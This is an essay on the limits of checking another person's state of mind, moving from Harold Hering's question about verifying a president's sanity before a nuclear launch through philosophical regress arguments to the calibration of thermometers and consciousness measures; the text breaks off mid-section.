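# The limits of verifying another person's cognitive state, and the regress of checking the checkers

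## What it takes to check someone else's state of mind

Verifying a cognitive state means establishing, from the outside, whether another person is conscious, alert, sober, sincere or capable of sound judgement. Anaesthetists do it during surgery and police officers do it at the roadside. They rely mostly on signs, such as a brain trace, a breath sample or an answer to a question, which someone must then interpret. The device can be faulty and so can the person reading it, so a careful observer has reason to check them as well, and that further check is open to the same doubt. Philosophers call the difficulty of inferring a mental state from outward signs the problem of other minds, and the need to support each check with another the regress of justification. Doctors, engineers and military planners face both problems in practice, usually with limited time.

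### A launch officer's question

In 1973 Harold Hering, a US Air Force major, was training at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California to become a nuclear missile launch officer. After a class that had touched on pre-emptive strikes, he asked the instructor how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president". That is the version that made him known, and Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?* repeats it. The instructor told him to put the question in writing, and his letter is drier. In the parts he read aloud in Radiolab's radio documentary *Nukes* (2017), he wrote of "an invalid, unlawful order" and objected to taking one man's "health, personality and political considerations" on faith. The historian Alex Wellerstein, who helped to research the programme, mentions in *The President and the Bomb, Part III* (2017) the effort it took to establish,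 four decades later, exactly what Hering had asked. The president's sanity was thus one part of Hering's wider worry about whether anybody had checked the order at its source.

He had no complaint about the checks at his own level. Two officers decoded an incoming order separately, compared results and had to turn their keys at the same moment. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes the current procedure. The president reads out a code from a plastic card, the "biscuit", to a command centre, most likely the one in the Pentagon. That code establishes only that the caller is the president. The command centre converts the order into an encrypted message, reportedly about 150 characters long. Launch crews take a sealed card from a safe and compare its codes with those in the message. If they match, the crew knows that the order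 is authentic. Every step concerns who gave the order, and the codes would still match if the president were drunk, delirious or badly mistaken. The journalist Ron Rosenbaum, who has followed the case since the 1970s, described this gap in Slate by asking, "Who authenticates the authenticator?"

Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, which runs the US nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that officers who received a nuclear launch order out of the blue would ask the president what was happening and bring in senior advisers. He found it implausible that they would simply comply, though he granted that it was possible in theory. But asking questions takes time, and analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service say the president would have less than ten minutes to decide if missiles were already on their way. He also needs nobody's agreement. The crews in the bunkers receive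 codes and almost no context, so the informal check depends on a few senior officers and works best outside a crisis. Greg Weaver, another official with experience of the system, told Knight-Boyle that he worried little about a president who "went crazy" in peacetime and rather more about one who was erratic in a war.

In 1974, the year after Hering asked his question, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger became so uneasy about Richard Nixon's behaviour that he told military officials to come to him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger if Nixon gave them a launch order. Schlesinger had to improvise roughly the safeguard that Hering had assumed already existed. It relied on Schlesinger's impression of Nixon, and Knight-Boyle points out that subordinates had no obligation to follow the instruction. Wellerstein suspects that there is still no formal mechanism for judging a president's competence,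 and he is not sure what one would look like.

At the other end of the chain of command, the Air Force did examine the states of mind of its missile crews, who had to qualify under what was then called the human reliability program. In the program's present form, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025), a certifying official reviews the candidate's security investigation, personnel file and health records and conducts a personal interview. The Department of Defense's *DOD Instruction 5210.42* adds continuous evaluation after that, and its criteria include "emotional stability", "sound judgment" and a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons. The Department of the Air Force's own manual, *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024), is 68 pages long. As far as Wellerstein can tell, no similar screening applies to the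 president.

Hering's superiors told him to have more faith in his leaders and that he had no need to know. They took him out of training about six days before graduation. A military judge offered to tear up the question, but Hering declined. When he asked for a transfer to other duties, the Air Force withheld his promotion, removed his security clearance and permanently disqualified him from the reliability program. It made him retire once he had exhausted his appeals. He drove long-haul trucks and later counselled addicts for the Salvation Army.

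The Air Force had an argument worth considering. Sonya McMullen, a launch officer from 1997 to 2001, told Radiolab that deterrence fails if an adversary doubts that the crews will fire, and a crew that first checks the president's state of mind gives an adversary reason to doubt. General Russell Dougherty, who headed Strategic Air Command, reviewed the record of the case and reported that each time Hering said he would turn his key, he added a condition, such as if he thought the order was legal or if he thought the circumstances required it. Hering told Radiolab that this was false and that he would have turned the key every time, though with "a conflict of conscience".

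### The parts of a check

Every attempt to verify someone's state has four parts: a subject, an instrument, an interpreter, and grounds for trusting the instrument and the interpreter. The subject is the person whose state is in question. The instrument, which may be a breath analyser or just a conversation, produces a reading such as a number, a score or a transcript. The interpreter, a person or a system, turns the reading into a verdict such as "sober" or "fit for duty". Without those grounds for trust, the verdict is only somebody's opinion.

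The parts of a check are easy to identify at the roadside, where the driver is the subject, the analyser is the instrument, the officer is the interpreter, and the grounds for trust are a calibration record and the officer's training. In the inquiry into Hering's reliability, the hearings were the instrument and their record was the reading. Dougherty was one interpreter, and the grounds for trusting him were his rank and his statement that he had read the record thoroughly. Authentication codes were excellent for verifying a launch order, but a launch officer who wondered about the president's state of mind had no instrument for checking it, and therefore no reading to interpret.

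Suppose now that the grounds for trusting an interpreter consist of another check. A certifying official passes the launch officer, a superior has vouched for the official, and someone once appointed the superior. A series like this, in which each step is relied on because a further step supports it, is a verification chain. At each link the same property matters, which one can call fitness: being in a state in which one's verdicts are reliable enough for the task. Wellerstein, who would like reliability criteria for presidents too, concedes in passing that handing the judgement to an evaluator brings problems of its own. (An old argument, which applies to far more than minds, says that any such chain must stop at something unchecked.)

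The value of a check also depends on whether the examiner asked the right question. Bruce Blair served as a launch officer around the time Hering was training to become one, and presumably went through the same screening. He worked out how to launch his missiles without authorisation (Rosenbaum, in Slate, gives their number as both 200 and 150), but never tried it. An examiner who judged Blair's temperament to be sound was right, but would have been wrong to take that as proof that no crewman could start a war alone.

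### Which states have a test

Alertness is probably the easiest to verify of the states people want to check. An examiner can turn on a light at irregular intervals over several minutes, have the person press a button each time, and count the slow responses. The test measures only behaviour, so it doesn't rely on the person's own opinion of how alert they are. It measures alertness only during those minutes, though, and that alertness may not last through a work shift.

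Some tests for intoxication are chemical, and others are behavioural, such as walking a straight line. Alcohol on the breath is evidence of what a person drank, and an unsteady walk is evidence of how the body is coping with it. But an employer or a passenger usually cares about impaired attention or judgement, and a practised drinker may walk well while both are poor.

Behaviour can be good evidence that a patient is conscious, but not that they are unconscious. A patient who repeatedly squeezes the doctor's hand on request is almost certainly conscious, but one who does nothing may be unconscious, paralysed or deaf. Doctors have mostly had to wait for patients to tell them afterwards that they were aware but could not move, so the evidence depends on the patients' reports and memories.

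Sincerity poses a different problem, because the person's own report is what is in doubt. No known behaviour reliably distinguishes liars from honest people. Observers therefore compare what someone says with facts they can establish independently, which works for claims about past events but hardly at all for claims about what the speaker intends.

The remaining state is soundness of judgement, which Hering asked about. A psychiatrist assesses it by asking the person to explain a decision, its alternatives and its likely consequences, and then judging the explanation. This method also relies on self-report, and it depends heavily on the psychiatrist, who needs some idea of what good reasoning about the decision would sound like. Wellerstein observes that mentally ill people can be remarkably lucid and can give reasons for what they do. He also thinks an ordinary president who gives a rash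 order under pressure is a likelier danger than an insane one. If he is right, the check would have to detect bad judgement in someone with no disorder to diagnose. Outcomes are not a reliable test either, because sound decisions sometimes turn out badly, and after a nuclear launch the evidence would come too late.

### Other minds

A sceptic may doubt that any of these tests reaches a mind at all, since the movements and words I observe in you could occur with a different experience behind them, or with none. John Stuart Mill answered by analogy that my own cries accompany pain and you are built as I am, so yours probably do too. The standard objection is that this generalises from a single case. In a 1982 essay, John McDowell rejected the assumption, shared by Mill and the sceptic, that observers only ever perceive outward behaviour and must infer the rest. He held that when someone is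 in pain and shows it, another person can simply see that she is in pain. Observers can be fooled by pretence, but McDowell replied that this shows only that the ability to see pain is fallible, not that the observer sees something less than the pain when it is real. If he is right, some knowledge of other minds needs no instrument and no inference. His view helps less with verification, which normally requires telling real pain from pretence, because a successful pretence looks the same to the observer. It also applies only when the other person is in view, as Nixon sometimes was for Schlesinger but not for a launch officer, who had only a string of characters.

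### Certainty, good reasons and error rates

In his letter, Hering asked himself "How will I know, or can I be sure", which are two separate questions. Certainty requires evidence that leaves no room for error. A justified belief requires good reasons, and people with good reasons are sometimes wrong. One might also want a known error rate, which is how often a method of checking goes wrong over many cases. A woman who has been married for thirty years may have excellent reasons to think that her husband is drunk without knowing how often such judgments are wrong. A technician may know that a device errs in 5% of cases but have no idea why it works.

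The distinction matters when somebody says that a state of mind "cannot be verified", because the argument behind the claim often rules out certainty but not the other two aims. Hering's request was fairly modest. He told Radiolab he wanted to hear that some check on the president existed. A true answer of yes would have given him a justified belief, though not certainty. Nobody could have given him an error rate either, because nobody has a set of launch orders, sorted into sound and unsound, on which to try out a test.

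When such a set of cases exists, two numbers describe how well a test performs. In a hypothetical example, an alertness test screens 1,000 crew members, 100 of whom are actually too tired to work.

| | Too tired | Fit to work |
|---|---|---|
| Test flags the person | 90 | 45 |
| Test passes the person | 10 | 855 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

Sensitivity is the share of tired people whom the test flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of fit people whom it passes, here 855 out of 900, or 95%. Both are needed, because a test that flags everybody has a sensitivity of 100% but is useless. If a test produces a score, the examiner can usually raise one number and lower the other by moving the cut-off. A stricter cut-off catches more tired people but also sends more fit people home. The chance that a flagged person is really tired is a different figure, 90 out of 135 in this table,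 or two thirds, and it would fall if tiredness were rarer.

Whoever drew up the table had to know already who was tired. The actual state of affairs against which a test's verdicts are scored is called the ground truth, and the reliability program shows how hard it can be to establish. Dougherty would have entered Hering as a correct detection, an officer who might not turn his key, while Hering would have entered himself as a false alarm. They disagreed about what he had said at the hearings and about what reliability is. Rosenbaum, who thought the screening requirement absurd, wrote in Slate that it amounted to a willingness to kill millions with no questions asked. On that definition, Hering's question counted against him. If "sound judgment" includes wanting to know that an order is lawful, it counted in his favour. Collecting more cases like his would not settle which definition to use,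 because someone would first have to assign each case to a column of the table.

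## Why every finite chain of checks ends in something unchecked

To settle whether Hering was a correct detection or a false alarm, someone would need a standard of reliability. The natural way to test a standard is to see whether it sorts the clear cases correctly, but people who disagree about the standard will also disagree about which cases are clear. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm, in *The Problem of the Criterion* (1982), admitted to being obsessed with this circle and was tempted to say that nobody has begun to philosophise without facing it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* states it as two questions: what do we know, and how are we to decide in any particular case whether we know? Answering either seems to require answering the other first.

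Chisholm recognised only three responses, according to the same encyclopedia's *Roderick M. Chisholm*. Sceptics conclude that we cannot say how much we know. Methodists choose a criterion first and accept whatever verdicts follow from it. Particularists begin with cases they are sure of and derive the criterion from those. Chisholm was a particularist, although he ultimately found every solution unappealing. Practical testing often begins with sure cases too. Someone designing a sobriety test can try it on people who have drunk eight whiskies in front of witnesses, because nobody will dispute that they are drunk, but Hering's case offers no undisputed examples to start from.

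### The argument in six steps

A similar difficulty affects chains of checks even when everyone agrees on the standard. Each check has presuppositions, which are things it relies on but does not test, such as the condition of the sensor or the eyesight of the person reading the display.

1. A check supports its verdict only if its presuppositions hold.
2. Checking a presupposition means carrying out a further check, which has presuppositions of its own.
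3. A chain of checks therefore goes on for ever, loops back to a check it has already used, or stops.
4. Nobody can carry out an endless series of checks.
5. If the chain loops back, nothing outside the loop supports the loop as a whole.
6. So every chain that anyone completes rests on something unchecked, which is either its last element or an entire loop.

Loops are the least obvious case, because each element in a loop has been checked in some way. If a technician adjusts two breath analysers to match each other, they will agree whether their readings are right or wrong.

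The six steps are hard to dispute and fairly harmless. A sceptic also needs the premise that nobody has good reason to rely on what nobody has checked. If that is true, doubt about the unchecked element extends to every verdict that depends on it. In most of their replies, philosophers accept that practical checking stops somewhere but reject the sceptic's extra premise.

The sceptical version of the argument dates back at least to Sextus Empiricus, who lived in the second or third century. His *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* credits "the later Sceptics" with five modes, or ways of bringing an opponent to suspend judgement: disagreement, infinite regress, relativity, hypothesis and circular reasoning. Disagreement gives people a reason to ask for support, and any attempt to supply it leads to a regress, a circle or an unsupported hypothesis. These three outcomes are now commonly called Agrippa's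 trilemma, after the sceptic who supposedly devised the modes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014), modern sceptics question whether knowledge is possible, whereas the Pyrrhonists questioned whether belief is rational. Their challenge therefore still applies to an examiner who gives up on certainty and asks only for good reasons.

Aristotle had met the argument centuries earlier, from people who asked who is to judge whether a man is healthy. The question leads to a regress because each judge's competence needs confirmation from another judge. In a passage of the *Metaphysics* quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology*, he compared it to puzzling over whether we are now asleep or awake, and observed that people who raise such puzzles do not act as if they were in doubt. That seems right about sleep but is less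 convincing about health, because an employer who doubts the company doctor may well find another.

### Wright on presuppositions and trust

The British philosopher Crispin Wright developed a modern version in his half of *On Epistemic Entitlement* (Wright and Davies, 2004). He begins with measuring his desk. If he gets 1.75 metres, his evidence for that length is no stronger than his independent grounds for thinking that the tape was properly calibrated and that he read it carefully.

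Wright calls such an inquiry a cognitive project. His *On Epistemic Entitlement (II)* (2014) defines a project as a question paired with a procedure that someone might competently carry out to answer it. Finding out about the weather by looking outside and finding out by reading the forecast in yesterday's newspaper are different projects with the same question, and they can go wrong in different ways.

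By his definition, a proposition is a presupposition of a project if doubting it in advance would rationally commit someone to doubting the project's significance or competence. The words "in advance" matter because some beliefs give a person reason to distrust a test only after seeing the result. A police officer who is convinced that a driver is sober will distrust a high reading when it appears, but the driver's sobriety is not a presupposition of the breath test. Doubts about the sensor are different because they would undermine any reading.

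Wright sorts these presuppositions into three broad groups. The investigator's faculties must be working, the circumstances must suit the method, and the concepts in the question must be sound. An anaesthetist who wants to know whether a patient is conscious presupposes that her eyes and memory are working, that nothing in the operating theatre is disturbing the trace, and that "conscious" is definite enough for the question to have an answer.

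The point about faculties applies even to trivial inquiries. Wright imagines counting the books on a shelf in his office and arriving at 26. He has relied, without checking, on his eyesight, his memory, his ability to count and the assumption that no books appeared or disappeared while he counted. His eyes may seem to have served him well for years, but he may not have independently checked them on each occasion, and even if he did, he now relies on his memory of the results. If he had his eyes tested, he would need his eyesight to read the optician's report. Wright considers it a necessary truth that anyone who can claim a justified result has relied on specific presuppositions for which they have not gathered evidence.

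He argues that if no process of acquiring justification can have all its presuppositions secured beforehand, it makes no sense to require this, so he does not conclude that justification is impossible. He says people have an "entitlement" to trust certain presuppositions without evidence for them. A presupposition qualifies if we have no sufficient reason to believe it is false, and if any attempt to justify it would involve further presuppositions that are no more secure, and so on without limit. The project that relies on it must also be worth carrying out, meaning that we need it or can gain by it without losing anything.

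Wright insists that the attitude has to be trust, because a working assumption would be too weak. Suppose somebody has raised a doubt about the only tape measure in the house. One may still measure the table and say how long it is, assuming the tape is accurate, but one cannot rationally believe the result while keeping an open mind about the tape.

Wright tests whether his conditions would license trust in anything at all with the example of someone who predicts the winners at Newmarket races by rolling dice. The method presupposes that dice can predict winners. Anybody can check this by comparing the predictions with the results, and the presuppositions of that comparison are more secure, so the second condition fails. It would also fail for an uncalibrated breath analyser, since a technician can test it on a gas of known alcohol content. Wright's conditions would have given the Air Force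 little help when it told Hering to have more faith in his leaders. A medical examination of a president has presuppositions too, but the competence of several doctors is arguably safer to assume than the soundness of whoever holds the office.

### Unchecked and uncheckable

It is tempting to move from the claim that every chain leaves something unchecked to the claim that some things can never be checked at all. This is a mistake about quantifiers, the words "every" and "some". Write U(e, c) for "chain c leaves element e unchecked". The two claims are then:

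- ∀c ∃e U(e, c): for every chain, there is something that it leaves unchecked.
- ∃e ∀c U(e, c): there is something that every chain leaves unchecked.

Every finite chain of checks ends in something unchecked, but it need not be the same thing in every chain. For example, a ferry might have two officers, Ana and Ben. On Monday Ana tests Ben for alcohol before they sail, and nobody tests Ana. On Tuesday Ben tests Ana, and nobody tests Ben. One officer goes unchecked each day, but it is a different officer each time.

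Tuesday's result is worth nothing if Ben was drunk that day. A passenger could ask the harbour master to test Ben as well, but then the harbour master would be unchecked. Joining all these tests into one longer chain would still leave something unchecked, because the six steps apply to chains of any finite length. The steps do not determine which element is unchecked, so someone worried about a particular presupposition can usually design a check for it and leave a different one unchecked. Wilfrid Sellars made a similar point about science in 1956. He thought it was rational because it corrects itself and can put any claim in jeopardy, though not all claims at once.

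Wright accepts the distinction. He grants that one could investigate at least some of the presuppositions in a given case, and he describes the rest as not resting on any cognitive achievement "to date". Showing that a presupposition is uncheckable requires an argument about that particular presupposition, and several such arguments exist.

Sometimes something goes unchecked only for practical reasons. Ana's blood alcohol level on Monday probably can't be measured on Tuesday unless somebody kept a sample. Hering could not examine the president from a bunker, but a doctor in Washington could have.

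A deeper reason is that every possible check might depend on what it is meant to test. Wright's example is the belief that one is not dreaming. To gather evidence for it, a man would have to carry out some procedure, such as pinching himself. The evidence is no better than his grounds for thinking that he really carried out the procedure rather than dreamed it, so he needs the conclusion before he can get the evidence. But this problem applies only to a person's checks on himself, and someone else may easily be able to check the same state. A nurse at the man's bedside can check whether he is asleep, and Wright finds it compelling that a belief about whether someone else is dreaming has to rest on evidence.

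A method is also hard to check when there is no other way to learn the facts it reports. Some philosophers believe in a faculty of intuition that tells us what is possible and what is necessary. Testing its reliability would require comparing its output with facts about possibility obtained in some other way, and there may be no other way. Tests for private experiences face a version of this problem whenever the subject's own report is the only standard available.

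The last argument concerns other minds directly. Wright sets it out as three propositions:

1. Her behaviour and physical condition are in all respects as if she were in a certain mental state.
2. She is in that state.
3. There are minds other than my own.

A person's behaviour is evidence that they are in pain, but it does not guarantee it. According to the sceptic, it counts as evidence only for someone who already has reason to believe that such behaviour generally goes with pain, and the only way to support that belief is to infer it from cases of people in pain, so the reasoning is circular. McDowell would reject the argument at the start, since he denies that we always have to infer a person's pain from something else. For those who accept that starting point, the general link between behaviour and mental states is a plausible candidate for something uncheckable, because any evidence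 about anybody's mind would presuppose it.

Wright's entitlements do not clearly cover the belief that other people have minds. His second condition concerns presuppositions that we could try to justify, though doing so would lead to an endless series of further projects. With other minds, we have no idea how to begin. He sketches another kind of entitlement that might fill the gap, but concedes that he has not so far applied it to minds. He is more hopeful about a narrower doubt. If we grant that other people have minds, trusting behaviour as a guide to them seems no worse off than trusting induction, the practice of generalising from observed cases.

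The assumption that other minds exist matters less than one might expect when verifying a particular state, because it applies equally to a drunk driver and a sober one. If it is false, every verdict about anyone's state of mind is wrong, and if it is true, the examiner still has to determine which state the person is in. The quality of a particular verdict depends on other assumptions, such as that the sensor works and the officer is alert, and somebody can check most of these.

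### Stopping, looping and going on

Sceptics deny that any of the three ways a chain can go is respectable. Each has its defenders.

Foundationalists hold that some beliefs can support others without needing support themselves. Descartes wanted one that was certain and found it in "I am, I exist", which anyone confirms by doubting it. This may be an exception to the rule that every check has untested presuppositions, but nothing follows from it about whether another person is sober. Hume ended his chains in facts present to memory or the senses and dismissed the possibility of an infinite chain. Graham and Pedersen (2020), in *Recent Work on Epistemic Entitlement*, report that the classical programme eventually collapsed because its supposedly secure starting points did not exist and the steps from them were not secure enough. The dominant view today is more modest, holding that perception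 gives immediate but fallible support to the beliefs it normally causes, and that contrary evidence can remove this support. Chisholm similarly treated memory and the senses as innocent until proven guilty.

The standard objection is that the stopping point is arbitrary. Suppose an officer says she can simply see that a man is unsteady and needs no further reason to believe it. We can ask her whether such beliefs are likely to be true. If she says no, or has no opinion, she should not rely on them. If she says yes, she has given a further reason, so the chain has not stopped. A modest foundationalist can answer that she was justified before anyone asked. That is plausible, but then she may not be able to state her justification when asked.

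Coherentists accept loops, or something like them, but hardly anyone defends a plain circle in which a claim ends up supporting itself. An example of Wright's shows why such a circle adds nothing. A visitor to a zoo sees striped animals and concludes that they are zebras, which implies that they are not disguised mules. But the stripes are good evidence of zebras only if she already has reason to discount a disguise. Wright argues that looking at the animals therefore cannot make her more confident that they are not disguised. If she was 95% sure of that beforehand, her confidence that they are zebras cannot go above 95%, however long she looks. For much the same reason, an instrument's own readings cannot raise our confidence in the instrument.

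Most coherentists hold the more careful view that justification belongs to a whole set of beliefs, and that each belief is justified by belonging to that set. This is closer to how people investigate a doubtful case. A slurred voice, a smell of whisky, an empty bottle and a high alcohol reading support one another, and each would be weaker evidence alone. But a well-prepared false alibi is also coherent. Agreement is strong evidence mainly when the pieces of evidence could have disagreed independently, and coherence alone does not show that they could. The philosopher Ernest Sosa has also asked whether this form of coherentism is really a kind of foundationalism.

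The remaining view, infinitism, has few supporters. Its chief defender, Peter Klein, began publishing on it in 1998. Infinitists hold that a chain of reasons must not repeat itself and that no reason in it is good enough without another behind it. They do not require anybody to recite an infinite list, and they grant that every chain people actually cite comes to an end. But they claim that it is always legitimate to question the last reason, so an answer should be available. This has some appeal as a description of good checking, since a laboratory deserves more confidence if its staff can answer the next question about its equipment.

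The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several objections. Aristotle pointed out that nobody can get to the end of an infinite series, and having the reasons merely available may not help if we cannot grasp them all. Critics have also asked for a convincing example, since real conversations probably never call for more than ten reasons. Another objection is that infinite chains are too easy to build. To support any claim P, one can say "Q, and if Q then P", then "R, and if R then all of that", and so on without end. The same recipe works for the denial of P, so an endless chain cannot by itself tell us which to believe. Finally, Jonathan Dancy argued that inference gives only conditional support. A verdict is justified if the calibration is, which is justified if the reference sample is, and if everything is conditional in this way then nothing turns out to be justified outright.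 (How much probability survives along such a chain is a separate question, and one that has numerical answers.)

### Reliable without proof, certain without evidence

Reliabilists challenge the sceptic's extra premise. The first of the six steps requires a check's presuppositions to hold, but it doesn't require anyone to have shown that they do. Tyler Burge, the reliabilist whose work Graham and Pedersen discuss at length, thinks that a belief has warrant when it comes from a competence that is working normally and is reliable in normal conditions, even if the believer has no argument for its reliability. Burge points to small children and animals, who seem to have warranted beliefs about what they see although they cannot give reasons for them. On this view, a woman who reliably recognises when her husband is drunk knows that he is drunk, even if nobody has tested her.

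This is a strong answer to the claim that unchecked means unknown, but it is weaker for someone who has to decide whether to believe her. Whether she knows depends on whether her judgement is reliable, and she may feel equally sure either way. Wright complains that views of this type leave us no better placed to tell whether we have knowledge. He distinguishes having a warrant from claiming one, and compares claiming one to a claim of guilt or innocence, which people must defend in court. A child can have perceptual knowledge without defending anything. But an examiner usually gives a verdict so that others can act on it, and in a drunk-driving case she may have to defend it in court. If the defence asks whether the analyser was accurate, the officer cannot reply that she has no view but knew the man was drunk if it was.

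Jeremy Fantl makes a related argument that reliability alone cannot make a belief's justification complete. If a belief rests on a perfectly reliable process, and the believer later gets good evidence that the process is reliable, the belief becomes better justified. Reliabilists can accept this and say that knowledge does not require complete justification. The gain in justification still explains why people keep calibrating devices that already work.

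In *On Certainty*, Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked that whenever we test anything, we presuppose something we do not test. Historians check the story of Napoleon, he observed, but not whether all the reports about him rest on forgery and deception of the senses. Someone doing a calculation does not wonder whether the figures on the paper are changing by themselves. Wittgenstein called such propositions hinges, because they have to stay put if the door is to turn. He held that exempting them from testing is part of what it means to investigate, and not just a result of lacking the time to investigate everything.

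Wittgenstein's remarks fit the way examiners behave. An officer who seriously doubted whether the digits on her display were staying in order would have no better reason to trust a second display, her notebook, or any other test she could think of, so she could not settle the doubt. But a proposition can be indispensable to an activity and still be false, as in astrology. Hinges also change. Around 1950, Wittgenstein gave the example that he had never been on the moon, and he thought that doubting this would undermine nearly everything else he believed. Since 1969, whether a person has been on the moon has been an ordinary factual question that one can look up. What one generation treats as beyond testing may only be something that nobody has yet had a reason or the means to test.

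Wright's presuppositions are mostly more local than hinges. We take the existence of a material world for granted in every inquiry, but whether a certain officer's eyes are working tonight matters only to tonight's inquiry. This makes entitlement more useful than hinges for thinking about a particular check, but also more open to objections.

### Jenkins's objection to entitlement

One argument Wright considers for trusting without evidence goes back to Hans Reichenbach. In Wright's illustration, Crusoe is starving on an island where the only food is strange, brightly coloured fruit, and he has no evidence that it is edible. He should eat it anyway, because it will save him if it is edible and leave him no worse off than starving if it is not. His reasoning is sound, but it does not make the fruit any more likely to be edible.

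Carrie Jenkins objected in 2007 that Wright's entitlements in general seem to show only that we do well to accept certain things, which would leave the sceptic's question unanswered. She wrote that the thought of an evil demon who feeds us false sensations is troubling because it makes us reconsider whether it is rational to think our senses accurate. It hardly affects what is practical, since we would probably do best to trust our senses anyway and hope. Duncan Pritchard made the same complaint and added that we already knew scepticism was impractical.

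Wright answered in 2014 that the goal a practical reason serves determines what kind of reason it is. If someone trusts her senses in order to gain true beliefs, her reason is epistemic (concerned with knowledge) because her goal is truth. But he also saw a problem with this reply. Suppose a benevolent demon offers to teach a mathematician powerful new methods if she first brings herself to believe Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes) without a proof. She would gain many true beliefs, but something would still be wrong with believing the conjecture. A real entitlement therefore also requires that accepting the proposition not compromise legitimate standards of belief.

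Wright argues that the mathematician compromises them but the ordinary observer does not, because the standard the observer seems to violate is incoherent. Under that standard, we should accept nothing without evidence. But we can recognise something as evidence only if we already accept other things, such as that experience has some bearing on the world. The only way to meet the standard is to stop inquiring altogether, which Wright compares to a morality that forbids all action in case some of it does harm.

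He seems to be right that nobody can be at fault for failing to do the impossible. That means the observer isn't irrational, but it gives her no reason to think her eyes are working tonight. Jenkins's objection therefore still mostly holds for anyone with a practical interest in verification. A surgeon who asks whether the patient is awake wants to know how likely that is, and would not be reassured to hear that the anaesthetist is entitled to her belief.

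Wright concedes part of this. He worries that if the foundations are merely trusted, everything built on them might be merely trusted too. He answers that this does happen, but only to claims about what we know. An officer can still know that a driver is drunk, because if her eyes and the analyser are in fact working, she has good evidence of it. But she can't claim to know that she knows it. She is only entitled to claim that she knows it, because that claim depends on things she has taken on trust.

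The 2014 paper ends with an open problem. Most things people accept without evidence are not entitlements, and Wright has no general principle for telling entitlements from prejudices and fixed ideas. Consider an examiner who has always taken fluent speech as a sign of sobriety. He has no reason to believe he is wrong, and every method he knows for judging sobriety relies on listening to people talk, so he may think he meets both of Wright's conditions. In fact he fails the second, because a blood test could expose his mistake on safer grounds. But if he had never heard of a blood test, he could not find that out by examining his own assumptions.

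## How instruments are calibrated against states only the subject has

Calibrating an instrument means establishing what its readings indicate by comparing them with cases whose state is taken as known. A technician can calibrate a breath analyser with gas of a known alcohol concentration, but there is no equivalent reference sample for consciousness. A researcher who wants to know which brain trace goes with being awake has to record people who are awake, and she identifies them by their saying so or squeezing her hand when she asks.

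A researcher calibrating an instrument sorts her subjects by what they say or do, then looks for a reading that differs between the groups. The resulting instrument agrees with reports and behaviour, but she hardly needs it for people who can talk. She wants it for a patient who can't move or a witness who may be lying, when she has no report, or none she trusts, to compare with the reading. She has to assume that what held for the subjects she calibrated it on also holds for these people. If a reading contradicts a report, she can't tell which is wrong without first deciding which to believe.

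Some philosophers have concluded that tests for consciousness cannot be calibrated. *Calibration in Consciousness Science* (2023), by Matthias Michel, quotes Alvin Goldman's version of the argument, which is that a brain measure can validate verbal reports only if it accurately measures consciousness, and no one could establish that it does without relying on verbal reports. Michel thinks this argument rests on a fallacy, and his main evidence comes from the history of the thermometer.

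### Thermometers before temperature

The philosopher and historian Hasok Chang described a very similar circle in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). NYU's lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, explain it. We can't directly observe a quantity X, such as temperature, so we infer it from something we can observe, Y, such as the height of a column of mercury. This requires a law, X = f(Y), that gives the temperature for each height. But to test the law we would need to know X as well as Y, and we can only find X by using the law.

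The problem had practical consequences. Suppose we mark three thermometers at the freezing and boiling points of water and divide the space between into a hundred equal parts. They then disagree everywhere in between:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, tried to find the best liquid for a thermometer by mixing hot and cold water. He expected equal amounts of freezing and boiling water to end up halfway between the two, at 40 on his 80-degree scale. Mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so he chose mercury. His calculation assumed that a given amount of heat warms water by the same number of degrees whether it is cold or hot. John Dalton denied this, and nobody could settle the matter without a thermometer they already trusted.

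Even a thermometer's fixed points were hard to establish. De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive out the air, and the water then reached 112.2°C before it boiled explosively. Granados Mateo explains in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that scientists eventually used the steam above the water, at a specified pressure, because its temperature was steadier.

In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault required less than De Luc had, only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another, whatever the true temperature was. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer stood at 350°C, mercury in crystal read 360.5°C and mercury in ordinary glass read 354°C. Air thermometers filled at different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of each other. Regnault's apparatus did include a mercury thermometer, but he used it only for a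 small correction at moderate temperatures, where its faults hardly mattered.

Agreement of this sort doesn't prove accuracy. The two breath analysers, for example, agreed because they had been adjusted to match each other. Regnault's test can rule out a bad instrument, since a thing can't have two temperatures at once, but an instrument that is consistently wrong can still pass. Chang accepts this, and describes how scientists improved their instruments anyway. They started from a standard they knew to be imperfect, used it to build a better one, and then used the better one to correct the first. He calls this epistemic iteration. The first standard for temperature was the skin. People gave early instruments some trust because they rose when things felt hotter, and later trusted them over the skin. When Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury in the nineteenth century, he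 used an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple. None had been proven at such temperatures, but their readings converged on about −40°C.

So a standard can be good enough to begin calibration even if it later has to be replaced. Goldman's argument fails in its general form, because it would also have ruled out thermometers.

### What carries over to minds

Michel argues that researchers on consciousness already have two imperfect standards, task performance and subjects' reports about their own experience. In a typical experiment, a shape flashes on a screen, and the subject says whether it was a square or a diamond and then whether she saw it or guessed. Psychologists use her first answers to measure how well she can tell the shapes apart, with the formula d′ = z(H) − z(F). H is the share of diamonds she calls diamonds, F is the share of squares she calls diamonds, and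 z converts each share into a distance on the normal curve. Pure guessing gives 0, and shares of 84% and 16% give about 2.

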